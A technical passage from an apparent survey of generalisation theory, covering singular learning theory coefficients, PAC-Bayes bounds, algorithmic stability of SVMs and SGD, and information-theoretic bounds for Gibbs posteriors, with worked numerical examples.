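Most of C comes from the proof, which confines the parameters to a small region and rounds generously at each change of coordinates. A direct calculation gives a far smaller number. Suppose every entry of U and V has a uniform prior on [−1, 1], and the true matrix is a product of two factors whose entries lie inside that range. Keep the first two columns of U and the first two rows of V within ε of their true values, keep the other eight rows of V within ε of zero, and leave the rest of U free. This restricts 2,200 parameters,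 so the region has prior probability ε^2200, and the average of K over it is at most 2.5ε². With the best ε,

A(t) ≤ 1100 [log(t/440) + 1].

At t = 1,000,000 this is about 9,600, less than the 15,100 from λ log t alone. The coefficient 1100 is 1% above the exact λ. So in this example, a careful estimate of the volume at moderate t matters much more than the difficult algebra that gives the exact λ.

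The theorem also holds if λ is replaced by any upper bound on it. λ is the smallest of the coefficients at the individual optimal parameters, so the coefficient at any one of them is an upper bound. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a formula for the coefficient at many such points. For a mixture of two binomial distributions with d = 3 parameters, the formula gives ¾, which is half of d/2. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with smooth activation functions, and these match the known values for networks with a single input.

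### ReLU networks

Wang and Yang use an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ that Nagayasu and Watanabe proved for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The bound applies when the inputs are bounded or non-negative and the true function is itself a ReLU network, no deeper than the fitted one and with no wider layers. In that case, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the true network, however large the fitted network is.

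The proof again works by finding a large region of good parameters. The weights that copy the true network must be accurate to about 1/√n, and each contributes ½ to the bound. A redundant unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias outputs zero, because the signals from the layer below are non-negative, so its outgoing weights can take any value. A redundant layer can act as an invertible linear map, which the output layer reverses. If inputs are unbounded and can have either sign, the argument for redundant units fails in the first hidden layer, and the bound gains a term that grows with the fitted width. Wang and Yang avoid this term in practice because they assume that all admissible networks have bounded outputs, which generally requires bounded inputs.

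For example, if the true network has 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 5 units and one output, it has 61 parameters, and λ is at most half of that, 30.5. A fitted network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 1,013,001 parameters, so this bound is far below half its parameter count, which is over 506,000.

In this construction, the constant C grows with the size of the fitted network. About 995,000 weights into redundant units of the second hidden layer must be negative. Under a prior symmetric around zero, each adds log 2 to C, for a total of about 690,000 nats. By comparison, 30.5 log n is only 421 at a million samples. A different region might give a smaller constant, but the theorem leaves C unspecified, so it does not show that the error is independent of the fitted network's size at any practical n.

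The result also assumes that the truth is a ReLU network. Nagayasu and Watanabe relax this assumption, requiring only that some network approximate the truth with a KL divergence that vanishes faster than 1/n. If no finite network represents the function exactly, the approximating network generally has to grow with n, and half its parameter count grows with it.

### Where the extra logarithm comes from

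The asymptotic excess loss of the Bayes prediction is λ/n, and that of a single posterior draw is (λ + ν)/n. Wang and Yang's bound is of order (λ log n)/n. Even without its constants, the bound is larger than the Bayes prediction's excess loss by a factor of log n, which is 13.8 at a million samples.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives λ log n as the leading term of model complexity and λ/n as the leading term of generalisation error. Summing λ/n over sample sizes up to n gives approximately λ log n, so dividing λ log n by n gives an average that includes the larger errors at small sample sizes.

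A change to the proof removes the logarithm without splitting the data. Since Q does not depend on the training set, it can serve as its own prior in the bound on E_Q[K_n]. The KL term there disappears, which by itself halves the coefficient of λ log n in the theorem. Next, replace φ in the bound on E_G[K] with a prior proportional to φ(w) exp(−nK(w)/(4c)). This prior depends on the unknown data distribution but not on the sample, so the proof allows it. At β = 1/c the result is

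E_G[K] ≤ (4c/n) [A(6t_0) − A(t_0) + 2 log(2/δ)], where t_0 = n/(4c).

The constant C cancels in the limit, and the difference tends to λ log 6, or about 1.79λ. The bound is then of order λ/n, as in the asymptotic theory, but it still has the factor 4c. PAC-Bayes researchers call this kind of prior "localised".

A finite-sample version requires a limit on how fast A grows. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents a suitable assumption, due to Catoni. It states that there is a number d_φ such that, for every t, the average of K under the distribution proportional to φ(w) exp(−tK(w)) is at most d_φ/t. That average is the derivative of A, so A(6t_0) − A(t_0) is at most d_φ log 6 at every n. As t grows, t times the average tends to λ, so d_φ is at least λ. But d_φ can be much larger than λ if the posterior shifts abruptly between regions at moderate sample sizes, so applying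 the result to a large network would still require a bound on d_φ.

### Which posteriors the theorem covers

The limit on β excludes the ordinary Bayes posterior in regression. With normal noise of variance σ², Bayes' rule corresponds to β = 1/(2σ²) for squared loss, while the theorem requires β < 1/(16B² + 2σ²). For B = σ = 1, these values are 1/2 and 1/18. Part of the gap is due to the general form of the condition, since a direct calculation for normal noise works for any β below 1/(2σ²). But at exactly 1/(2σ²), the bound on E_G[K] is vacuous, for the same reason that the excess log loss gave no bound at β = 1.

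The theorem does not apply to a single trained network either. The proof relies on G minimising the sum of training loss and divergence from the prior, and a single weight vector has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. A distribution produced by gradient descent with random initial weights and data order could have finite divergence, but the theorem does not show that it is close to G. Levine lists as a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

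## Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability measures how much the learned model's loss changes when one training sample changes, so it applies to any algorithm. It requires neither a prior nor a distribution over learned parameters.

Let A(S) be the parameters that an algorithm A learns from the training set S, and let S^i be the same set with a fresh sample Z_i′ in place of Z_i. The algorithm has uniform stability γ if

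|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S^i), z)| ≤ γ

for every training set, every swap and every point z. If the algorithm makes random choices, ℓ stands for the loss averaged over them. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the definition in a version that removes a sample. Swapping a sample can at most double the constant.

### The identity behind the bounds

The expected generalisation gap is exactly an average of such changes:

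E[L(A(S)) − L_n(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(A(S^i), Z_i) − ℓ(A(S), Z_i)].

The proof takes each loss on the right in turn. The model A(S^i) was trained without Z_i, so Z_i is new data for it, and the first loss averages to the expected loss of a model trained on n samples. The second is the loss on a training sample, and its average over i is the training loss.

The expected generalisation gap equals the average replace-one stability for every algorithm and every loss with a finite mean. Each term in this average is at most γ, so the expected gap is too.

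The identity compares losses at the sample that changes, so the generalisation gap can be large even when the learned function hardly changes at almost every point. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training input. Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong and the data are dense. The classifier has zero training error but errs on about 18% of new noisy labels (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the gap is about 18 percentage points. A new point's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be any of the n samples, so removing one sample changes the prediction there with probability at most 1/n. At the removed sample itself, the loss changes about 18% of the time.

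### From the average to one training set

Bousquet and Elisseeff also bound the gap on the training set at hand. For losses between 0 and 1, one swap changes the expected loss by at most γ and the training loss by at most γ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity can stray from its mean when no single sample affects it much. It gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(A(S)) − L_n(A(S)) ≤ γ + (2nγ + 1) √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

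The right side contains γ√(2n log(1/δ)), which goes to zero only if γ shrinks faster than 1/√n.

A support vector machine (SVM) shows what this requires. It learns a linear classifier w from inputs x_i of length at most 1 and labels y_i = ±1 by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i) + μ‖w‖².

The first part is the hinge loss, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Let w and w′ be the minimisers before and after a swap. Because of the penalty, each objective is higher at the other's minimiser than at its own by at least μ‖w − w′‖². The two objectives differ only in one sample, and the hinge loss changes by at most the distance between the weights. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives 2μ‖w − w′‖² ≤ 2‖w − w′‖/n, so the weights move by at most 1/(μn) and γ ≤ 1/(μn).

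With 10,000 samples and μ = 0.01, γ is at most 0.01, so the expected gap is also at most 0.01. But the high-probability bound at δ = 0.05 is 2.47, which is useless because the loss is capped at 1.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, explain the weakness in the original argument. Take the model trained with a fresh sample in place of Z_i, and let g_i be its expected loss minus its loss on Z_i, averaged over the fresh sample. The gap differs from the average of the g_i by at most 2γ. Each g_i has mean zero given the other samples, and changing any one of those samples changes g_i by at most 2γ, so the covariance of any two g_i is at most 4γ². The original argument bounds each g_i separately and adds the bounds, so it would give the same result even if all n were the same random variable.

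With the covariances included, the root-mean-square gap is at most 4γ + 1/√n. Feldman and Vondrak first proved a bound of this order. Chebyshev's inequality turns it into a bound of (4γ + 1/√n)/√δ on the gap. For the SVM with 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the figures are:

| Penalty μ | Stability γ | Original bound on the gap | Bound from the covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0.047 |
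| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.47 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 24.6 | 1.83 |

These bounds use the hinge loss capped at 1, which is never below the error rate. The smallest gap, at μ = 1, is not useful because the weights then have length at most ½, so no output exceeds ½ in size and the hinge loss is at least ½ on every sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff note more generally that a uniformly stable algorithm has to depart from minimising the training loss and accept some training errors.

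Chebyshev's inequality is poor when δ is very small, because the bound grows as 1/√δ. Feldman and Vondrak replaced this with a logarithm in 2018. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, then improved how the bound depends on γ, and Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof and removed a logarithm. Without constants, the results are:

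| Bound | Term that depends on γ | Gap when γ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γ log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n (log n + log(1/δ)) | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n log(1/δ) | (log n)/√n |

All four bounds also contain √(log(1/δ)/n), which remains even if γ is zero. A stability of 1/√n is common, for instance when the penalty μ is itself of order 1/√n. But the improvement is mainly in the rate. With the constants in Bousquet and colleagues' proof, γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, their bound falls below 1 only at about 100 million samples. They also show that the inequality underlying their bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of log n. Their example uses functions that need not come from a stable learning algorithm, so the best possible bound for stable algorithms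 remains open.

According to *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026), Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy obtained a faster rate for the excess loss in 2021, with a bound of order 1/n under a Bernstein condition. The same type of assumption improves PAC-Bayes bounds.

### Stochastic gradient descent

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds the stability of SGD in terms of the number and size of its steps. At step t, SGD picks a training sample and subtracts η_t times the gradient of that sample's loss from the weights, where η_t is the step size. The proof compares two runs that have the same starting weights and random choices but use training sets that differ in one sample.

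Suppose that the loss is convex, its gradient has length at most ρ, and the gradient changes by at most h times the distance moved. If η_t ≤ 2/h, a step on a sample that both sets contain cannot push the two runs apart. With probability 1/n, the step uses the sample that differs, which adds at most 2ρη_t to the distance. After T steps the expected distance is at most (2ρ/n) Σ_t η_t, so

γ ≤ (2ρ²/n) Σ_t η_t.

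The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For P passes through the data with a constant step size η, it is 2ρ²ηP. With ρ = 1 and η = 0.01, it is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten, regardless of the number of samples n. For a fixed number of passes, more data lowers the bound only if the step size shrinks as n grows.

If the loss also has curvature of at least c in every direction, steps on shared samples bring the runs closer together. γ is then at most 2ρ²/(cn) for a small constant step size, however long training lasts.

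Small steps keep the gap down but slow the fitting. Hardt and colleagues balance the two for convex losses by choosing the step size to suit T. If D is the distance from the starting weights to those with the lowest training loss, the average of the weights over the run has an expected excess loss of at most

(Dρ/√n) √((n + 2T)/T).

This is of order 1/√n after one pass and remains so after many.

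For non-convex losses between 0 and 1, they require step sizes of at most a/t for some constant a, and prove

γ ≤ (1 + 1/(ha))/(n − 1) × (2aρ²)^(1/(ha+1)) × T^(ha/(ha+1)).

When the loss is non-convex, SGD steps on samples that the two datasets share can push the two runs apart. The stability proof works because SGD usually takes many steps before it first uses the changed sample, and by then the steps are small. Full-batch gradient descent uses every sample from its first step, and Hardt and colleagues note that it is not uniformly stable for non-convex losses.

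The bound is very sensitive to h. With n = 10,000, T = 100,000, ρ = 1 and a = 0.1, it rises from 0.028 at h = 10 to 3.3 at h = 100. A constant step size η satisfies the condition only if a is at least ηT. The exponent of T is then close to 1, and the bound is about T/n, which exceeds 1 after the first pass.

Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of image and language networks from the same random seed on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the two sets of weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. This distance and the generalisation gap often rose together, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. The theoretical bound is therefore loose, though it depends on quantities that matter. Hardt and colleagues left open whether momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, harms stability. *Stochastic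 Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) argues that training with momentum remains stable.

### Uniform stability and the singular fluctuation

The proposal that links singular learning theory to stability treats uniform stability as very similar to the singular fluctuation ν. The exact identity supports this only for average stability. Under log loss, a draw from the Bayes posterior has an expected gap of 2ν/n to leading order, so its average replace-one stability is also 2ν/n. Uniform stability is at least this large and can be much larger.

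Take a coin with a uniform prior over its probability of heads. After h heads in n tosses, the expected log loss of a posterior draw on another head is

1/(h + 1) + 1/(h + 2) + … + 1/(n + 1).

Replacing a tail in the training set with a head removes the first term. If the training set has no heads before the replacement, the loss falls by 1 nat, so γ = 1 for every n. But if the coin's true probability of heads is strictly between 0 and 1, ν = ½ and the average replace-one stability is about 1/n. At 1,000 tosses, γ is therefore about a thousand times the average stability.

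With unbounded data, uniform stability can be infinite even when ν is finite. In the normal model with unit noise and a flat prior, ν = ½ if the model is correct. Suppose 100 samples have mean 0, and one of them changes from 0 to 1,000. The posterior mean moves from 0 to 10, which raises the loss at 0 by 50 nats. This increase grows without limit as the replacement value grows.

Average stability also has an exact connection to movement of the posterior. Let G_S be the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β. Swapping Z_i for Z_i′ multiplies its density by exp(β[ℓ(w, Z_i) − ℓ(w, Z_i′)]) and a constant. Taking logarithms and averaging under both posteriors, as for an added sample, gives

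E[KL(G_S ‖ G_{S^i}) + KL(G_{S^i} ‖ G_S)] = 2β × expected gap.

At β = 1 under log loss, the two divergences therefore add up to about 4ν/n, twice the total for adding a sample, because a swap removes one sample and adds another.

### How stable is a Gibbs posterior?

For losses between 0 and 1, the Gibbs posterior also has a worst-case guarantee. Swapping one sample changes its density at any w by a factor of at most e^(2β), because the exponent changes by at most β and the normalising constant by a factor of at most e^β.

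Differential privacy is a stability condition that Dwork and colleagues developed to protect individual records. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one sample multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^ε. One draw from the Gibbs posterior is 2β-differentially private.

This also bounds the algorithmic information I(W;S). For independent samples, I(W;S) is at most n times the largest KL divergence that one swap can cause. The logarithm of the density ratio varies over a range of at most 2β, so by Hoeffding's lemma this divergence is at most β²/2. Hence

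I(W;S) ≤ nβ²/2.

The standard information bound on the expected gap, √(I(W;S)/(2n)), is then at most β/2. A direct calculation also gives γ ≤ β/2.

At β = 1, the temperature of ordinary Bayesian inference, the bound on the gap is ½ no matter how many samples there are. This assumes losses between 0 and 1, but ordinary Bayesian inference uses log loss, which usually has a wider range. If the log loss lies between 0 and B nats, the bound becomes B²/2. The gap cannot exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once B reaches 2. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for learning with a KL penalty also covers the Gibbs posterior. For losses between 0 and 1, it bounds the effect of removing a sample, and the bound is β. This is also uninformative at β = 1, because the effect cannot exceed 1.

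The asymptotic gap at β = 1 is 2ν/n, so these bounds miss a factor of 1/n. A smaller β makes the bounds useful but weakens the fit. With 60,000 samples and β = 1/√n, γ is at most 0.002, but βn is only 245, so the data influence the posterior about as strongly as 245 samples would at β = 1.

### Priors that use all the data

Stability also permits PAC-Bayes priors that depend on the whole training set, because a prior that no single sample can change much mostly reflects the data distribution. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, let an ε-differentially private algorithm choose the prior from all n samples. The usual bound still holds if one adds to the KL divergence a cost of

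nε²/2 + ε√((n/2) log(4/δ))

nats, plus log 2.

The argument compares the actual prior with one chosen from separate data. If k is the term above, privacy ensures that the probability of any event involving the prior and the training set is at most e^k times its probability with the separate prior, plus δ/2. This applies to the event that the PAC-Bayes bound fails, so applying the bound with failure probability e^(−k)δ/2 keeps the overall failure probability at most δ. The smaller failure probability adds k + log 2 to the penalty.

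With n = 60,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the cost is 3.0 + 3.6 = 6.6 nats, about 0.0001 per sample. But such strong privacy limits what the prior can learn. Suppose the centre of the prior is one draw from a Gibbs posterior with β = ε/2:

| ε | β | βn | Cost (nats) | Cost per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 300 | 6.6 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 336 | 0.0056 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30,000 | 30,363 | 0.51 |

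At ε = 0.1 the data influence the prior about as much as 3,000 samples would at β = 1. Setting aside 3,000 samples to learn the prior would raise the penalty per sample by about 5%. By this rough comparison, privacy is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds about 6,400 nats. An ε of 1 is too large, because the bound on the error rate would be 40% even with no training error and no divergence from the prior.

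Sampling exactly from a Gibbs posterior is also intractable for large networks, so Dziugaite and Roy approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with added noise. They prove that a Gaussian prior remains usable if its centre is close enough to a private one, and report non-vacuous bounds in cases where other distribution-dependent bounds were vacuous.

*PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues, 2018) assumes stability but not privacy. Its prior is a Gaussian with variance σ² centred at E[A(S)], the average of the learned weights over all possible training sets. This centre is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the particular training set drawn, so the prior is valid. The learned distribution is a Gaussian with the same variance centred at A(S), so the divergence between the two is again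 the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

If swapping one training example changes the weights by at most b, this distance is at most b√n (1 + √(½ log(1/δ))) with probability at least 1 − δ. We can therefore use stability to bound the divergence without computing the prior. For the SVM, b = 1/(μn).

With 10,000 samples and μ = 0.01, the case where the original stability bound was 2.47, the divergence is at most 2.8/σ² nats at 95% overall confidence. If σ = 0.3 and y_i w·x_i is at least 1 on every training sample, the noise flips at most 0.04% of the training predictions, and the noisy classifier's error rate is at most about 0.6%.

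In this example, an ordinary prior centred at zero has a divergence of ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which is smaller than the stability bound whenever ‖w‖ is below 2.36. Rivasplata and colleagues compared their bound with Bousquet and Elisseeff's in SVM experiments and concluded that theirs appeared to be the first stability-based bound with non-trivial values. They hoped to apply it to neural networks, but this would require knowing how far one sample can move the weights in SGD.

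### The random-label objection

Zhang and colleagues' objection to uniform stability matters in their own experiment, where the gap was 90.22 points on random labels and 14.25 on true labels. Since γ bounds the expected gap for every data distribution, the training procedure must have a γ of at least about 0.90 if the random-label run was typical. Uniform stability would then be unable to guarantee a gap below 90 points on true labels either. For a deterministic classifier under 0–1 loss, γ can only be 0 or 1, as Bousquet and Elisseeff note.

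The SGD bound has this problem too. It depends on the steps and on constants that hold for all weights and samples, and memorising random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning true ones. Dziugaite and Roy raise the same objection to a bound for Gibbs posteriors by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2013), whose main term is β²/2 per sample regardless of the labels. At large β, weights drawn from the Gibbs posterior overfit randomised labels but not real ones, so the bound must be loose on real data.

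Average replace-one stability distinguishes the two networks, but it equals the expected generalisation gap, so measuring it does not explain the gap. A useful measure would have to depend on the data and be easier to bound than the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes much of modern stability theory as a move towards weaker or data-dependent definitions.

Bousquet and Elisseeff had already studied a stability measure that averages over training sets from the actual data distribution. Let s be the expected absolute change in the loss on a training sample when that sample is removed. With n training samples and losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is at most √((1 + 12ns)/(2nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. If a network fits its training set perfectly, s is its expected error when trained on one sample fewer. For the CIFAR-10 networks, s is about 0.14 with true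 labels and 0.90 with random ones. At δ = 0.05 the bounds are 4.1 and 10.4, so they rank the networks correctly, but both are far above 1, the largest possible gap.

For models that fit their training data perfectly, Bousquet and colleagues suggest replacing the training loss with the leave-one-out error. The relevant change is then the change at a new point, which can be tiny even when the gap is large. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, this change is at most 1/n. With 10,000 samples, Bousquet and Elisseeff's leave-one-out bound implies that the classifier's error exceeds the leave-one-out error by at most 8.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, even though its uniform stability is trivial. The same approach would suit neural networks, but computing the leave-one-out error directly takes n training runs, and Bousquet and colleagues say more work is still needed to prove useful stability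 results for realistic algorithms of this kind.

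## Mutual information between weights and training data

Unlike uniform stability, the mutual information I(W;S) depends on the data distribution, so it can be small when a network trains on true labels and large when the same network trains on random ones. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky (2017) describe this dependence as an advantage over stability and the VC dimension. They also treat low mutual information as a form of stability.

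### The square-root bound

Suppose that ℓ(w, Z) is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² for every w. Compare the joint distribution of W and S with an "independent" one, in which each keeps its own distribution but W ignores S. Under the independent distribution, the average training loss equals the expected loss. The expected gap is therefore the difference between two averages of the same function, and the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof applies. For any number t,

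t E[L(W) − L_n(W)] ≤ I(W;S) + log E_ind[exp(t(L(W) − L_n(W)))] ≤ I(W;S) + t²σ²/(2n).

The second step uses the independence of the n samples. Choosing the best t of each sign gives

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S)/n).

Russo and Zou first proved a bound of this kind for a finite list of candidate models. Their bound uses the mutual information between the candidates' training losses and the final choice. This is never larger than I(W;S), and the two are equal if the learner uses the data only through the training losses, as a Gibbs posterior does. Xu and Raginsky extended the result to infinitely many candidates.

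For example, picking one of 1,000 classifiers reveals at most log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats about the data. With 10,000 samples and a loss between 0 and 1 (σ = ½), the expected generalisation gap is at most 1.9 percentage points, whatever the selection rule.

The bound corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound with the best fixed prior, because I(W;S) is the expected KL divergence from the learned distribution to the oracle prior P_W. But it concerns an average over training sets, and a guarantee for a single run costs much more. Xu and Raginsky show that the gap stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ if

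n ≥ (8σ²/α²)(I(W;S)/δ + log(2/δ)).

For the choice among 1,000 classifiers, with α = δ = 0.05, this requires about 113,000 samples, compared with 738 for a classifier chosen without the data. The information term contains 1/δ because a learner with low average information can still occasionally memorise its training set.

### Two kinds of information

The algorithmic information I(W;S) is easy to confuse with the parameter information I(θ;S), because the two are equal when the true parameter θ is drawn from the prior and W is drawn from the Bayes posterior given S. In that case (W,S) and (θ,S) have the same joint distribution.

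The chain rule separates them. Since W depends on θ only through the data,

I(θ;S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;S|θ).

The last term is the algorithmic information, averaged over possible truths. The other term on the right is what the weights reveal about the true distribution, which is what a learner should pick up. For a normal mean with unit noise and a standard normal prior, the values in nats are:

| Samples | Parameter information I(θ;S) | About the truth, I(W;θ) | Algorithmic, I(W;S given θ) |
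|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.199 | 0.876 | 0.323 |
| 1,000 | 3.454 | 3.108 | 0.346 |
| 100,000 | 5.756 | 5.410 | 0.347 |

Almost all the growth is information about the truth. The algorithmic part levels off at ½ log 2.

The same happens in any regular model that contains the true distribution. For large n, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and that estimate varies around the true parameter with the same covariance as the posterior. The variance of W across training sets is therefore twice its variance given one training set, and I(W;S) tends to (d/2) log 2, while the parameter information grows as (d/2) log n.

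In a singular model with a fixed truth and m = 1, the expected KL divergence from the Bayes posterior to the Bayesian prior φ grows as λ log n. As for any fixed prior, this divergence is the sum of I(W;S) and KL(P_W‖φ). The exact formula for Gibbs posteriors below implies that I(W;S) stays bounded, so the λ log n growth comes entirely from KL(P_W‖φ), which does not depend on the particular training set the learner received.

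The square-root bound remains valid when λ log n replaces I(W;S), because the divergence from φ is never smaller than I(W;S). However, λ does not control how much the weights depend on the sample. In the earlier example with misspecified noise, the extra noise raises the algorithmic information from ½ log 2 = 0.35 to ½ log 5 = 0.80 nats but leaves λ unchanged.

### Down to single samples

Each term in the chain rule for I(W;S) conditions on the earlier samples. For independent samples, conditioning on none of the others can only lower the term, and conditioning on all of them can only raise it. Writing Z_{−i} for all samples except Z_i, this gives

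Σ_i I(W;Z_i) ≤ I(W;S) ≤ Σ_i I(W;Z_i | Z_{−i}).

The terms on the right are the erasure information. Each compares the learned distribution with the average distribution that results from redrawing Z_i while keeping the other samples. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence to this average is at most the average divergence to P_{W|S^i}, the distribution learned after one swap. Hence

I(W;S) ≤ Σ_i E[KL(P_{W|S} ‖ P_{W|S^i})].

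An algorithm whose output distribution barely moves when one sample changes therefore has low algorithmic information. This is an inequality in one direction only.

The terms on the left lead to a sharper bound. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli applied the change of measure to each training loss ℓ(W, Z_i) separately and obtained

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2σ² I(W;Z_i)).

The three sums can differ greatly. In an extreme case, each sample is a fair bit, and W is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Any single bit is independent of W, so Σ_i I(W;Z_i) = 0 and the gap is zero for every loss. The whole training set determines W, so I(W;S) = log 2. Given the other bits, each bit also determines W, so the erasure information is n log 2. With 100 samples and a loss between 0 and 1, the individual-sample bound is 0, the bound from I(W;S) is 0.059, and replacing I(W;S) with the erasure information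 raises it to 0.59.

### An exact formula for the Gibbs posterior

For a Gibbs posterior, an information measure gives the gap exactly. Adding to I(W;S) the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the independent distribution to the joint one, gives the symmetrised information I_SKL(W;S). The added term is known as the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards). Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove that

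expected gap = I_SKL(W;S)/(βn).

The proof is short. When the two divergences are added, the logarithms of P_W cancel, which leaves

I_SKL(W;S) = E[log G(W)] − E_ind[log G(W)].

For the Gibbs posterior, log G(w) = log φ(w) − βnL_n(w) + F, where F depends only on S. The terms log φ(W) and F have the same average under both distributions, so they cancel too. This leaves βn times the difference between the two averages of L_n(W), and that difference is the expected gap. The argument does not require a bounded loss or independent samples.

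At β = 1 under log loss, the expected gap is 2ν/n to leading order. It follows that

I_SKL(W;S) → 2ν.

This limit for singular models is derived from two published results, neither of which states it as a theorem. Aminian and colleagues obtain the regular case directly: the limit is d if the model contains the truth and tr(IJ⁻¹) if it does not, which agrees with Watanabe's formula for ν. Since I(W;S) is at most I_SKL(W;S), it also stays bounded for the Bayes posterior. In the model y = w³x + noise with true w = 0, the symmetrised information tends to about 0.56, while the posterior's expected divergence from the Bayesian prior grows as (1/6) log n.

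Aminian and colleagues also prove that several other measures of movement give the same gap:

| Comparison, with KL divergences in both directions | Exact value | Limit for the Bayes posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution of W and S against independence | βn × gap | 2ν |
| Posterior from the training loss against the one from the expected loss | βn × gap | 2ν |
| Posteriors before and after swapping Z_i, summed over i and halved | βn × gap | 2ν |

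In the second row, the posterior that uses the expected loss is proportional to φ(w) exp(−βnL(w)). It depends on the data distribution but not on the sample, like the localised prior that removed the logarithm from Wang and Yang's bound. So for Gibbs posteriors, stability and information are exactly related, and at β = 1 the coefficient is ν.

The individual-sample quantities do not add up so neatly. In a regular model that contains the truth, their limits at β = 1 are:

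| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Σ_i I(W;Z_i) | d/4 |
| I(W;S) | (d/2) log 2 ≈ 0.347d |
| Erasure information | d/2 |
| I_SKL(W;S) | d |

Symmetrised information has no general chain rule either. Aminian and colleagues give a learner with two binary samples for which the joint value (0.733) is less than the sum of the individual values (0.840). After a small change to the learner, the joint value (0.274) exceeds the sum (0.251).

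*Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) connects these quantities to two standard scores for choosing between models. The Akaike criterion estimates expected loss by adding a penalty of d/n to the training loss. For the Bayes posterior in a regular model, this penalty is I_SKL(W;S)/n. The Bayesian information criterion approximates the free energy per sample, and its penalty, (d log n)/(2n), is the leading part of the posterior's KL divergence from the prior. For singular models, the penalties are 2ν/n and (λ log n)/n respectively.

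Chen and colleagues also tested random-feature models with comparable numbers of parameters and samples. As they added parameters, the expected loss rose, peaked and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The marginal likelihood did not show this pattern, and the mismatch depended strongly on the prior.

### What the square root loses

At β = 1 the generalisation gap is of order 1/n, and I(W;S) is bounded. The square-root bound is then of order 1/√n, so it is larger than the gap by a factor of order √n, even when computed with the exact value of I(W;S).

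Combining the square-root bound with the exact formula does not recover the factor. The formula implies that the gap is at least I(W;S)/(βn), and the bound then implies that the gap is at most 2σ²β. For losses between 0 and 1 this upper limit is β/2, the same value that stability gave, and it does not shrink as n grows if β is fixed.

Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, halve this bound in a different limit, where n grows while βn stays fixed. The data then never influence the posterior more strongly than βn samples would at β = 1. For bounded losses, I(W;S) falls as 1/n and tends to half the symmetrised information. For losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is at most slightly more than β/4. The constant 1/4 cannot be improved, because the gap approaches β/4 in their example of a learner choosing between two fixed guesses about a coin.

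Zhu and Bu's formula for the gap in this limit is β times the variance of ℓ(W, z) − L(W) over the posterior, averaged over z. At β = 1 with a growing sample, the posterior concentrates and L(W) hardly varies, so the formula reduces to the posterior variance that defines ν. Other parts of their analysis do not carry over to the Bayes posterior. For fixed βn, they prove that the individual symmetrised informations add up to the joint information to leading order, but for a normal mean at β = 1 their sum is only half the joint information.

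The extra factor of √n comes from σ², which measures how much the loss varies between samples. Most of that variation is common to all good parameters. Subtracting the loss of the best parameter w_0 leaves the expected gap unchanged, because that loss has the same average on training data as on new data. The difference D = ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(w_0, Z) varies much less than the loss itself.

Suppose D satisfies Wang and Yang's condition, which limits its variance to cK(w). Repeating the change of measure with D gives

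expected gap ≤ √(2c E[K(W)] I(W;S)/n),

provided the best value of t lies in the range that the condition allows. For the Bayes posterior, E[K(W)] is (λ + ν)/n to leading order, so the bound is of order 1/n.

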